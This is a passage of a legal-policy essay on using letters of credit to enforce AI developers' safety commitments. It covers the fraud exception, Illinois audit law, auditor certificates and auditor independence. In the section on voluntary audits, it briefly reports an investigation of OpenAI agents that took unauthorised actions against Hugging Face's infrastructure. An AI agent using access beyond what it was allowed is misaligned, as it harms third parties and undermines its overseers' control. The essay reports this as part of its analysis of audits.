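D might also suspect that a demand was political, especially if T were a regulator. American courts faced many such complaints after the Iranian revolution of 1979. American companies had sold equipment and services to the Shah's government and supplied standbys through American banks. When the new government took over and the contracts collapsed, Iranian banks demanded payment. The companies said these demands were revenge or plunder.

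In *American Bell International v Islamic Republic of Iran*, decided in August 1979, a federal judge in New York refused to stop payment of about $30 million. Bell had been working on Iran's communications network and said Iran owed it money. The judge thought Iran might honestly want back part of its advance payment now that the work had stopped. He found that Bell had not shown "the kind of evil intent necessary to support a claim of fraud".

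In *Itek Corp v First National Bank of Boston* (1984), by contrast, the appeal court upheld an injunction against payment because the Iranian side "did not even have a colorable claim". Itek had contracted to supply optical equipment to Iran's war ministry, but the US government cancelled its export licence. The contract allowed Itek to withdraw in that event and released its guarantees. Flint cites the court's remark that it would be unfair to allow a demand when the contract "plainly shows" that the beneficiary may not make one.

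The different contracts explain much of the difference between these results, but timing probably mattered too. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, American judges granted these injunctions much more readily. By then companies could also argue convincingly that they had no hope of recovering the money in an Iranian court, which made the ordinary requirement of irreparable harm easier to meet. It is hard to say how much the judges were also reacting to the hostage crisis.

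Some courts compromised by ordering the bank to give the company a few days' notice before paying. Such an order would help D because the ICC's guarantee rules don't require D's bank to warn D before paying T.

A political motive would probably not be enough for D to stop payment. Even if the regulator disliked D's public statements and welcomed an audit finding against it, a genuine finding would give the demand an arguable basis. A clause like Itek's, stating exactly when the beneficiary may not draw, would protect D better. For example, the contract could forbid a demand if the auditor has withdrawn its finding in writing.

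### Tests that do not depend on dishonesty

Singapore's courts will also stop a demand on a performance bond if it is unconscionable, which roughly means so unfair or abusive that the beneficiary should not benefit from it. The applicant needs a strong preliminary case but does not have to prove dishonesty. In *CKR Contract Services v Asplenium Land* (2015), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the parties may agree in advance not to rely on this ground. Australia has a similar doctrine.

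Santander asked the English courts to adopt the doctrine in the NIDCO case. It argued that the Brazilian order and NIDCO's alleged financial condition made payment unconscionable. Fenwick Elliott reports that the trial judge refused because the parties had chosen English law, and the Court of Appeal did not let Santander appeal on this point.

The difference could matter if D broke a minor commitment. Suppose D published a test result two days late, before anybody noticed the delay, and T demanded the full $100 million. T would be telling the truth about the breach, so English law would give D no defence against payment. Under Singapore law, D could argue that the demand was unconscionable. T could reply that D had agreed to a fixed sum for any listed breach. If they chose Singapore law, T would be wise to ask for a clause excluding that ground.

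The UN Convention on independent guarantees and standbys avoids the word "fraud". Gao (2001), in *The Identity of the Fraudulent Party Under the Fraud Rule*, sets out the three grounds in its article 19, any of which must be "manifest and clear":

- a document is not genuine or has been falsified;
- no payment is due on the basis asserted in the demand and its supporting documents;
- the demand has no conceivable basis, judging by the type and purpose of the undertaking.

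None of these grounds depends on who lied or what the beneficiary believed. A forged audit report would satisfy the first even if T had been completely deceived. The problem must be "manifest and clear", which prevents applicants from using the article to raise any dispute about breach. To get a provisional order under article 20, an applicant must show a high probability that one of the grounds applies, using strong evidence that is immediately available.

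### Should courts have this power at all?

Flint would prohibit the injunctions. He argues that the exception dates from a time when merchants knew little about distant trading partners. Today an applicant can investigate the other side, name a convenient court or arbitrator in the contract, and require an independent certificate before the bank pays. He thinks applicants who skip these precautions later allege fraud to escape bad deals. Even when they lose, the beneficiary has waited for money it was supposed to receive at once.

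One of his examples is Jaffe, a car dealer who agreed to buy a $6 million yacht from a Chinese builder. Bank of America issued a standby that the builder's bank could draw on if the builder didn't repay its loan. Jaffe claimed he had wanted a "no boat, no money" condition, but he signed a letter without one, and he declined to get the expert advice a lawyer had recommended. The builder never built the yacht. A court blocked payment in May 2007 and allowed it only after a trial in 2009. Jaffe then had to pay $469,134 of Bank of America's costs, and the Chinese bank received the $150,000 security he had posted for the injunction.

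Flint does leave a narrow exception. His draft statute would require a bank to refuse payment if it actually knows of a forgery or material fraud, with the usual protection for innocent third parties. A court could not order the bank to refuse.

Buckley and Gao had already answered some of Flint's points. They argue that a right to sue afterwards is worth little if the fraudster has vanished, and that honest applicants would be reluctant to use an instrument that favoured one side so heavily. Flint replies that applicants can reduce the danger by choosing better documents. This is good advice for D, but it wouldn't help if somebody forged the audit report.

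Flint's narrow exception would also draw banks into the kind of dispute he wants to keep them out of. An applicant with convincing proof of fraud could no longer take it to a judge, and would instead take the proof to the bank and insist that the bank now had actual knowledge. The bank would then have to decide whether the proof was good enough.

Others want courts to intervene more often. In Ayres's *Standby letters of credit*, a barrister questions the English courts' reluctance to restrain demands when the companies are already in a dispute process. Hwaidi objects to the requirement that the bank know about the fraud. He also thinks that English judges rely too heavily on the contracts between the parties when deciding whether to grant an injunction. He wants them to consider who was commercially expected to bear the risk of fraud, and to distinguish a letter involving one bank from one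 involving a chain of banks.

Hwaidi's suggestion suits D's bond because it involves only one bank and no investors rely on that bank's promise, so stopping payment for a short time would harm fewer people than it would in a long chain of banks and investors. But the public would also rely on the bond, in a looser sense. If D could delay every demand in court for two years, as Jaffe did, the bond would put little pressure on D to keep its commitments.

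### Four demands on D's bond

Suppose D has promised in commitment 7 to restrict access to Model M, and the letter requires a report signed by Auditor A. T presents its demand, its supporting statement and such a report, which says that D failed to restrict access. The papers look correct, but in each of these four invented cases D has kept its promise.

| What happened | Likely result in England | Likely result in the United States |
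|---|---|---|
| Auditor A made an honest mistake, and T believed the report | The bank must pay | The bank must pay |
| Auditor A knowingly falsified the finding, and T did not know | The bank must pay | The bank may refuse, and a court may stop payment |
| Somebody forged Auditor A's report | A court may stop payment if T knew; otherwise the bank probably must pay | The bank may refuse, and a court may stop payment even if T did not know |
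| T knew that D had complied | A court may stop payment if D has clear proof and the bank knows | The bank may refuse, and a court may stop payment |

In the United States, D would need all four findings to get an injunction, so a court that believed D about the fraud could still refuse the injunction and leave D to sue T after payment.

**An honest mistake.** Auditor A accidentally examines an old version of Model M and reports that the access controls are missing. T has no reason to doubt the report. Under English law, T's demand isn't fraudulent because T honestly believes it is valid. It isn't fraudulent under US law either, because nobody forged the report or lied in it, and T isn't defrauding anyone. D must reimburse the bank, even if D can prove the auditor's mistake the same afternoon, and then claim the $100 million back from T under their contract.

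If D sends that proof to T before the bank pays, T should take it seriously. Once T accepts that the finding is wrong, it can no longer honestly demand payment.

A competitor bribes Auditor A to report falsely that the controls are missing. T knows nothing about the bribe. Auditor A is in the same position as the shipping agent in *United City Merchants*, and T is in the position of Glass Fibres. Under English law, the bank therefore has to pay, and D can sue the auditor and the competitor.

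The American result depends on how a court reads section 5-109. Gao points out that the words "by the beneficiary" appear only in the second of its two situations. The first concerns a "materially fraudulent" document and doesn't specify who falsified it. But White and Summers, in their treatise on the Code, say that a court may not grant an injunction if someone other than the beneficiary committed the fraud. The official comment supports Gao, since it requires the fraud to be either in the documents or committed by the beneficiary. A court would therefore probably treat the report as materially fraudulent, because the invented finding is the whole basis for T's demand.

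This difference gives D a reason to prefer American law and T a reason to prefer English law. Under English law, D bears the immediate cost of a corrupt auditor, because it must pay first and try to recover the money later. American law can leave an honest T without payment. That seems fair when D has kept its promise, since T has lost nothing. But T would worry that D could allege corruption after every unwelcome finding and ask for an injunction to block payment while a court investigated.

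Someone forges a report from Auditor A, copying its letterhead and signature, and sends it to T. This is the easiest fraud to expose, because Auditor A can disown the report with one phone call. If T took part in the forgery or knew about it, courts in both countries could stop payment.

If the forger also fooled T, the results may differ again. The first situation in section 5-109 expressly includes a forged document, although White and Summers's reading could complicate this case too. In England, *United City Merchants* left open what happens when a third party's forgery makes a document worthless. The Court of Appeal later refused to create a separate exception for worthless documents in *Montrod v Grundkötter* (2001), where a seller had signed an inspection certificate, mistakenly believing it was authorized to. Under English law, the bank would therefore probably have to pay T. In practice,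 an honest trustee would withdraw its demand as soon as it learned that the report was forged.

**A demand that T knows is false.** Auditor A has made the same honest mistake as in the first case, but this time D sends T the correct records. T's director writes to a colleague that D is right, then signs the supporting statement anyway because the money could fund useful research. Under English law the demand would be fraudulent because T could not honestly believe in it. In the United States T would be committing a material fraud on D, even though its motives were charitable and the audit report was genuine.

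D would have difficulty finding the director's message before the bank paid. Without it, D could show that its records were persuasive, but T could answer that it had found the auditor more persuasive. An English court would be unlikely to conclude that dishonesty was the only realistic inference. An American court would only need to find dishonesty more likely than not, which D might be able to prove if its records were very clear.

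The contract can make this case less likely. As drafted, it requires T to demand payment within 20 business days of receiving a trigger document, so if T learned of the mistake, it would have to either break the contract or sign a false statement. D and T could agree to suspend this duty if Auditor A withdraws the finding in writing. D would then have to persuade the auditor, and T would not have to judge D's evidence itself.

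## Paying on a published audit finding

D's letter of credit requires a report signed by Auditor A, but so far nothing specifies what the report must contain. This kind of bond works only if someone audits D, T can get the result, and the result shows clearly whether D kept its commitments. From 2028, Illinois law will require the audit and make most of the result public, but it may still be unclear from the result whether D kept its commitments.

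### The Illinois audit

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to enact a safety law for large AI developers. Its law goes further than the other two by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large AI developers, from January 1, 2028, to publish a safety framework, comply with it and hire an outside auditor every year. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. The auditor must have experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make any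 payment depend on the audit's result.

The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10 of the act, which covers the framework, the safety reports and the audit itself;
- any material deviations, with an explanation and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest;
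- the methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. The developer, not the auditor, makes the redactions, and it must send the redacted copy to the state.

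The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The 30 days start only when the developer receives the report, so T could not count on a finding by any particular date.

Under the act, a developer that breaks its own framework also faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and an adverse audit does not trigger it automatically. D's bond would put far more money at risk, and T could collect without a lawsuit.

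### Whether federal law has displaced it

Congress has not displaced the Illinois act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the past year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement. None is a statute. But the order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so Illinois may still have to defend its act.

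The most direct threat is a House bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the Illinois act among the bill's targets, because the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in third-party auditing and two other areas. The bill went to two House committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no further action by early September. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law would. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then, but its sponsors can reintroduce it. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported in September that a Senate draft would also override state laws.

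Audits would continue even if the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) passed, because the bill copies much of the Illinois audit duty. It would also add a stricter check on the largest companies by government-licensed verifiers.

| | Illinois audit | Federal audit (proposed) | Federal licensed verifier (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Compliance with section 10 of the act | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
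| How often | Every year | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer | The developer and the government at the same time |
| Must the report describe limits on access? | Not expressly | Not expressly | Yes |

The verifier's report would be the most useful to T because D could not withhold it from the government, and its readers would know what D had refused to show. But the report's subject does not match what the bond covers. D promised to do 12 specific things, and a verifier might decide that D had done all 12 but that its safeguards were still inadequate.

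D's letter should not refer to "the audit report required by Illinois law". Congress or a court might end that requirement, and the act also lets developers comply through an equivalent federal standard if the state designates one. D could then switch to the federal standard, and T would have no Illinois report to present.

### What voluntary audits look like

Until the Illinois duty starts, outside audits depend on the developers' consent. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies behind September's White House commitment have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have until the end of January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so an auditor could start work before there is a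 standard to audit against.

The outside reviews published so far are essays. In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage. METR broadly agreed with the conclusion but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. This is useful to other researchers, but nobody could tell from it whether a bond should pay.

A more recent review shows how a developer can affect the wording. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had taken unauthorised actions against the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* reports that the researchers spent six days at OpenAI and could read more than a thousand of the agents' logs. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information. After it commented, the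 researchers also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They said that the report identified every other omission relevant to their conclusions.

These changes probably did most readers little harm. They would matter much more if $100 million depended on whether the report called something a "failure" or a "gap".

### Why a report makes a poor trigger document

Suppose D's letter is payable on "an audit report finding that D breached its safety framework". Auditor A delivers a 140-page report. On page 62, A describes D's "partial adherence" to commitment 7, which restricts access to Model M. On page 9, A concludes that D "substantially complied" with its framework overall.

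The bank has five business days to decide whether the audit's finding of partial adherence is a finding of breach. Its clerk can compare documents but knows nothing about access controls. If the bank pays, D may argue that there was no breach and refuse to reimburse it. If the bank refuses, T may sue. In either dispute, a court would have to interpret the audit, which the letter was supposed to make unnecessary.

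The wording of the Illinois statute makes such reports likely. It requires the auditor to report whether the developer substantially complied and to list any material deviations, so an honest auditor can find substantial compliance and still list three material deviations. T would cite the deviations, while D would cite the finding of substantial compliance.

The statutory audit also covers matters unrelated to D's 12 commitments. For example, a developer must publish which languages each model supports. An auditor might report a failure to do this as a deviation, and D presumably didn't mean to stake $100 million on it.

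Length causes trouble as well, because a 140-page report gives D's bank 140 pages in which to look for a conflict with T's statement.

### A certificate for D's bond

Traders solved this problem long ago by separating the inspection from the document the bank sees. A grain inspector may take dozens of samples, but the bank gets one page stating the grade. The hazardous-waste regulator's one-sentence certificate works the same way.

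D's letter should therefore ask for a short certificate instead of the audit report. The contract would contain two forms, one clean and one adverse, and the bank would need only the adverse one. With invented details, it might read:

> To the Bank, under letter of credit no. 4471. Auditor A has audited Developer D for the year ____ under the Audit Terms dated December 1, 2027. D did not comply with commitment no. ____ in Schedule 1 to those terms. Signed for Auditor A by its lead auditor: ____ Date: ____

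The clerk can check everything here. The certificate doesn't explain the breach or estimate the damage, because an estimate of $2 million might lead the issuer to reject a demand for $100 million. It names the auditor because, under URDG article 3(f), the words "independent auditor" would let almost anyone sign. The letter should also name a second firm that may sign if Auditor A closes or withdraws.

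The letter should attach the form but should not require the certificate to be "exact" or "identical" to it. Under ISP98, small errors of spelling and punctuation don't matter when a certificate follows an attached form. If the letter requires identical wording, the certificate has to reproduce the form's wording exactly, including any typing errors.

The form works well in some situations and badly in others.

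Auditor A finds that D kept all 12 commitments and signs the clean form. Without an adverse certificate, T cannot draw, even if it has its own reasons to think that D broke a promise. If an employee of D later gives T convincing evidence of a breach, T can get the money only by persuading Auditor A to look again. This is a real drawback of relying on one named body, but the same reliance protects D from a hostile trustee.

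Auditor A finds that D restricted access to Model M all year, except that three contractors kept their passwords for two weeks after they left. Auditor A could call this partial adherence in a qualified report, but the certificate has no space for that, so it must decide whether D complied with commitment 7. The Audit Terms should make this decision easier by defining a breach in advance, for instance as any unauthorised access that lasts longer than 24 hours. Under that definition, Auditor A signs the adverse form. It can describe the contractors' access in its full report, which the bank never sees.

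If Auditor A writes "but the departure was minor" at the bottom of the form, the bank may not know what to do with it. The contract should forbid additions, and T should send back any certificate that contains one before going to the bank.

**A redacted finding.** D publishes the Illinois report with page 62 blacked out, saying, perhaps correctly, that the page would help hackers. If the letter required the published report, D would have removed the evidence against itself. The certificate avoids this problem because Auditor A sends it directly to T, and because it gives only the number of a commitment that D has already published, so it contains no secrets.

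D could still try to stop the certificate by calling it confidential. The Illinois act lets developers impose confidentiality requirements on their auditors. Radar Digital, citing Reuters, reports that some evaluators' contracts already forbid them to disclose confidential information without the company's permission. The Audit Terms, agreed before the audit begins, should therefore include D's irrevocable permission for the certificate.

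In August, Auditor A falls out with D over access to D's records and resigns without signing either form. T has no certificate to present, so it can't draw on the letter, just as if D had passed, although a resignation over access is often a bad sign. Better wording can't fix this when no certificate exists, so the bond needs a second trigger that depends on a date, like the one for a missing safety report.

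### Making the certificate final

After the bank pays on an adverse certificate, D could still sue T to recover the money and try to prove that it had complied with commitment 7. D and T can prevent this by agreeing that the certificate is final between them as well.

The English Court of Appeal upheld an agreement of this kind in *Alfred C. Toepfer v Continental Grain Co* (1974). The contract was for American durum wheat of a grade called No. 3 Hard Amber, and it made an official inspection certificate final as to quality. The inspector mistakenly certified wheat that was not hard enough for that grade. The court held that the certificate still bound the buyers, because they had agreed that it would be final.

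The rule makes sense in the grain trade, where a cargo may change hands several times before it arrives. Each buyer and seller can settle using the same document. If any of them could dispute the grade later, the others might have to reopen their sales.

Under the same clause, an honest mistake by Auditor A would permanently cost D $100 million. D could still challenge the certificate as fraudulent. It might also sue Auditor A for negligence, but a small audit firm couldn't pay a judgment of that size and would probably insist on capping its liability before taking the job.

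An AI audit also warrants less confidence than a grain inspection. An inspector tests hardness on a sample of kernels, and a second inspector can repeat the test on another sample. Checking many safety commitments takes judgement, and the methods are still changing. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

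D and T could limit finality to commitments on which competent auditors would probably agree. To find them, two firms could separately apply Schedule 1 to the same six months of D's records before the letter takes effect. If the firms disagreed about a commitment, D and T would rewrite it or leave it out. This would probably remove some of the most important promises, such as one to use "appropriate" safeguards, and keep narrower ones about dates, access lists and whether a named test took place. That is a loss, but if a certificate on a vague promise were final, the payment of $100 million would depend largely on chance.

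The auditor also has to follow the agreed method. In *Veba Oil v Petrotrade* (2001), a contract for gasoil made the inspector's findings final but specified one test for density, and the inspector used another. The Court of Appeal held that the certificate did not bind the parties, even though the inspector's test was more modern. If the Audit Terms required Auditor A to interview ten engineers and it used a better automated check instead, the certificate might not bind D, for the same reason. The terms should specify a method only where it matters, and otherwise let Auditor A choose.

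Clean certificates should also be final. Otherwise T could contest any finding in D's favour, while D would have to accept every finding against it, and D would be unlikely to sign.

### Will the auditor still tell the truth?

The most serious problem with the design is that it threatens the auditor's independence. An evaluator's criticism causes a developer some embarrassment today, but under D's bond a single signed finding would cost D $100 million. Suppose Auditor A earns $2 million a year for the audit (an invented figure). D could offer it many times that in other work and still spend less than $100 million. D would not need to say anything improper, because Auditor A would already know that D was its largest potential client.

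D could also narrow the audit without corrupting the auditor. It might exclude a model as "experimental", provide summaries instead of logs, or schedule the visit for its quietest month.

Going-concern warnings in financial audits are a close comparison. An auditor must include one in its report when it has substantial doubt that the company can survive the next year. Many loan agreements treat the warning as a default, which lets the lender demand its money back. The auditor's report can therefore cost the client a great deal of money, as it would under D's bond.

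The evidence on whether auditors give in is mixed. *Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty* (Carson and colleagues, 2013), a research review, found that roughly half of the American companies that went bankrupt had received no warning in their last audit report. Bankruptcy is hard to predict, though, and many companies that do receive a warning survive. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) tested the influence of money more directly. It found no sign that auditors who earned more from other work for a troubled company were less willing to issue the warning, and suggests that fear of lawsuits and of losing a good reputation outweighed the fees.

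In *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, Lennox (2000) estimated what audit opinion each of a group of British companies would have received if it had made the opposite choice about changing its auditor. He concluded that companies avoided bad opinions by choosing when to switch. If he is right, a company's freedom to replace its auditor is a greater danger than bribery of a particular auditor.

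An AI auditor would have weaker incentives to report problems than a large accounting firm does. Investors can sue accountants who miss signs that a company is failing, while the Illinois act gives private parties no right to sue over violations. A large accounting firm also has thousands of clients, whereas an AI auditor might have only six potential clients, and all of them would notice if its finding had just cost a competitor $100 million.

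The developers already want some control over what evaluators publish, even with no bond at stake. Radar Digital, again citing Reuters, reports that in early October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict editorial restrictions in their negotiations with outside evaluators. Anthropic acknowledged that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports and said it removes only confidential information and lets auditors disclose substantial changes. Both companies had publicly supported the evaluators' independence a few weeks earlier.

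Lenders sometimes ask a borrower's auditor to confirm that the borrower has kept the terms of its loan, and auditors word these confirmations to protect themselves. In the standard American wording, the auditor states only that nothing came to its attention to suggest a breach of the loan's terms "insofar as they relate to accounting matters". An auditor can sign that without investigating much. A safety auditor allowed to write its own certificate would probably choose similarly limited wording.

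### Protecting the auditor from the client

The best protection is to take the choice of auditor away from D. The Illinois act requires the developer to retain the auditor but doesn't prevent it from agreeing to let someone else choose the firm. The charity that watches T could choose Auditor A from a list of qualified firms for a single five-year term. D could not dismiss A or renew its appointment, and A's fees would come from a fund outside D's control.

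A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that reforms like this can work. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly chose a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution.

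The experiment made all of these changes together, so we can't tell how much the method of appointment contributed. The repeat measurements may have mattered most, and they are harder to copy at an AI company, where the evidence may be a log that only D holds. But a second firm could re-examine two or three commitments each year, chosen at random after Auditor A had finished. Auditor A would then know that the second firm might catch a false clean certificate.

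The Audit Terms should list the models, records and people that Auditor A may examine, and D should not be able to change the list alone, so that it cannot narrow the audit. Providing this access could also become D's thirteenth commitment. If D refused to hand over a listed log within ten business days (an invented limit), Auditor A could truthfully certify a breach of commitment 13 without guessing what the log contained. D would then have little to gain by hiding the log. By contrast, the federal bill would only require its licensed verifiers to describe such a refusal in their reports.

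Auditor A should also have a duty to sign one of the two forms by a fixed date, so that it can't just publish a report full of concerns that never reaches a conclusion. But this duty may also lead the auditor to sign the clean form in doubtful cases, since few people would take $100 million from a client over a close call. Schedule 1 could reduce that temptation by attaching smaller sums to smaller breaches, for example $5 million for publishing a test result late and the full $100 million for releasing a model without the promised safeguards. The auditor would still fill in only a number, and the bank would look up the sum in a copy of the schedule attached to the letter.

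Having the same firm do both the bond audit and the Illinois audit creates a further risk. A firm that wanted to avoid contradicting its clean certificate would have a reason to soften its public report as well, and the public would lose candid information it would have had without the bond. Using two firms would cost more, both would need access to D's secrets, and there may not be enough qualified firms. But a bond that made auditors less candid in the statutory audit could easily do more harm than good, so using separate firms seems worth the extra cost, at least until there is some experience of how auditors behave with this much money at stake.

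## Paying on a missing safety report

D's safety report is the natural choice for the second trigger, which still works if Auditor A resigns without signing anything. D promises to publish a report by a certain date, and T collects if D misses the deadline. But T can't present the bank with a report that doesn't exist.

Suppose, with invented figures, that D promises to publish a safety report by Friday 30 June 2028 and another by the end of the year, and that $20 million of the $100 million depends on these reports. Article 7 of URDG 758 lets a guarantee include a date or the lapse of a period without naming a document, so the bank can tell by itself that 30 June has passed. But the bank can't tell whether D published anything, so either somebody has to sign a document saying the report is missing, or D has to present the report.

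### T signs a statement

The simplest solution is for T to write, "D did not publish the safety report due on or before 30 June 2028." The guarantee rules already require T to say how D broke its promise, so this adds no paperwork.

T may not date its statement before the day it becomes entitled to demand payment, so it can't date one 30 June and send it the next morning. Under article 3, "until 30 June" includes that day and "before 30 June" excludes it, so a report that D published on 30 June would be on time under the first wording and late under the second. The contract should name a time zone, because 11 p.m. on 30 June in San Francisco is already 1 July in London.

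D bears most of the risk if T makes a mistake. Suppose D moves its reports to a new web page on 28 June, and T checks only the old page. T honestly believes the report is missing, so the bank pays $20 million and D has to recover it from T.

The contract can make this unlikely by stating that a report counts as published once it is on a named web page and D has emailed T a copy. It can also require T to warn D before signing the statement. For example, T might write to D on Monday 3 July, give D a week to point out the report, and sign on 11 July. The bank would ignore a condition that T must warn D first if the letter didn't require a document showing that T had done so. The letter should therefore require T's statement to say that T sent the warning and received no report.

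A false statement of this kind would be much easier to expose than a false audit finding. If D has an email showing that it sent T the report on 29 June and that T acknowledged it, an English court could well conclude that T was dishonest. D would seldom have such clear evidence in a dispute about access controls.

### A registry certifies that nothing arrived

D might still not want to depend on T's word. American courts have long accepted evidence from others that a document is missing. Rule 803(10) of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows a certificate that a diligent search of public records failed to find a particular filing. This works because the law requires people to file certain documents at a specific office, so if the office doesn't have one, probably nobody filed it.

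No such office exists for safety reports, which California's SB 53 requires developers to publish on their own websites. The law also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. That office could in principle certify that a summary hadn't arrived, but it has no obligation to do so for T.

D and T could set up a small private registry instead, perhaps at a university library. D would upload each report and get a dated receipt. From 3 July, if D had uploaded nothing, the registry would have to give T a one-line certificate saying so.

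The letter should require a certificate dated after 30 June. The rule against early dates covers T's demand and statement, but article 15 expressly allows other documents to bear earlier dates. A certificate dated 20 June could truthfully state that D had filed nothing, but it would not show that D had missed the deadline, because D still had ten days left to file.

If the registry loses D's upload and wrongly signs a certificate, D again has to recover the money from T, although the receipt should make that easy. If D publishes nothing and the registry closes, or its lawyers tell it to stay out of the dispute, T can't collect because it has no certificate. The letter should therefore name a substitute for the registry.

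### D presents the report

The bond can also work in reverse, so that nobody has to prove that a report is missing. D must show that the report exists, and T may draw if D doesn't. Article 13 allows the amount of a guarantee to fall when somebody presents a specified document, and the rules define a "presenter" to include the applicant. D's letter could work like this:

1. D may present its safety report to the bank on or before 30 June 2028. If it does, the letter falls from $100 million to $80 million.
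2. If D doesn't present the report, T may demand $20 million between 3 July and 29 September without an auditor's certificate.
3. If D did present the report, the letter goes back up to $100 million on 2 October, and the $20 million then secures the report due at the end of the year. Article 13 allows increases on fixed dates too.

D could instead put the $20 million in a separate letter that expires when D presents the report. The main letter should not include this expiry term, because presenting one report would then end the protection for all 12 commitments.

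T would still have to say what D did wrong. If D put the report on its website but forgot to send it to the bank, T couldn't honestly say that D had failed to publish it. The contract should therefore make delivery to the bank a separate duty, so that T can truthfully say D breached it. Similarly, a hazardous-waste regulator can draw on a letter of credit that is about to lapse just because the owner hasn't supplied a replacement.

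The reverse design puts the risk of error on D. If a courier delivers the report on Monday 3 July, T may take $20 million even though thousands of people read the report in June. This is harsh, but D can easily avoid it by delivering two weeks early. T has no equally easy way to protect itself against a registry that won't sign.

The guarantee rules leave gaps here because their drafters were mainly concerned with demands. The five-day limit for examining papers and the duty to send a rejection notice apply only to a demand, so the bank could leave D's report unread until July and then find a defect. The rules don't require the bank to tell T that the amount has fallen, so T might demand money that is no longer available. Article 26 extends a guarantee that expires while a disaster keeps the bank closed, but it doesn't extend D's deadline. D's letter should fill these gaps, starting by requiring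 the bank to accept or reject the report within five business days and to tell both sides.

| Design | If D published on time but somebody makes a mistake | If D published nothing |
|---|---|---|
| T signs a statement | T overlooks the report and collects, and D has to recover the money | T collects if it acts in time |
| A registry signs a certificate | The registry loses the report and T collects, and D has to recover the money | T collects only if the registry signs |
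| D presents the report | D delivers it late or with a defect, and T collects | T collects unless the bank accepts something else as the report |

### How bond investors deal with missing reports

The interest on a sustainability-linked bond depends on whether the company that issued it meets a target, such as lower emissions. Investors in these bonds also need a report to tell whether the company has met its target. ICMA's *Sustainability-Linked Bond Principles* (2024), the market's voluntary guidelines, make reporting and outside verification two of their core components. They also recommend that borrowers disclose in advance which events will change a bond's terms.

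Contracts differ on what happens if the report doesn't appear. According to freewritings.law (2023), failure to report is typically an event of default after a short grace period, unless the contract makes an exception. A default usually lets investors demand the whole loan back. In the bonds from the first half of 2023 that Reorg (2023) reviewed, however, a missing report was not a default and raised only the interest rate or the premium due on redemption.

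The bonds Reorg describes work much like the reverse design. The borrower keeps its lower rate by delivering the report, and investors don't have to prove anything if the borrower doesn't deliver it.

The extra interest is often small. Energy Connects' *L&Q Incurs Penalty on $400 Million of Bonds as ESG Target Missed* reports that the British housing association L&Q's rate rose from 2% to 2.125% when it missed a target. On $400 million, the increase comes to $500,000 a year. The price of the affected bonds went up because their holders would now earn more. Latham & Watkins' *Sustainability Linked Bond Issuers Miss Sustainability Targets* notes that the higher rate is investors' only contractual remedy for a missed target, and that some increases are arguably too small to matter.

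Ordinary corporate bonds have produced more litigation. In *Bank of New York v BearingPoint* (2006), the consulting company BearingPoint had failed to file its 2004 annual report on time with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its contract with bondholders required it to give their trustee copies of its reports within 15 days after filing them with the SEC. BearingPoint argued that it had no copies to provide because it had filed nothing. A New York judge disagreed and held the company in default, reasoning that the clause was meant to keep investors informed. The bondholders later excused the late reports in return for higher interest.

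Federal courts then accepted the argument BearingPoint had made, in cases about other companies. They held in *Cyberonics v Wells Fargo* (2007), *UnitedHealth v Wilmington Trust* (2008) and *Affiliated Computer Services v Wilmington Trust* (2009) that the 15 days started only when the company filed with the SEC, so a company that filed months late had not broken its promise to the bondholders.

D and T could easily make the same mistake. If D promised to "send T each safety report within 15 days of publication", it could keep the promise by never publishing a report. The deadline has to apply to the report itself, as the 30 June deadline does.

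Many convertible bonds issued after these cases include explicit terms for late filing. For the first several months, the only penalty is extra interest, often between 0.25% and 0.5% a year. Investors can demand their money back only after that.

### Three weeks late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and paying subscribers could use it immediately, but Google didn't publish the model card until mid-April, about three weeks later. In 2023, Google and other developers had promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models.

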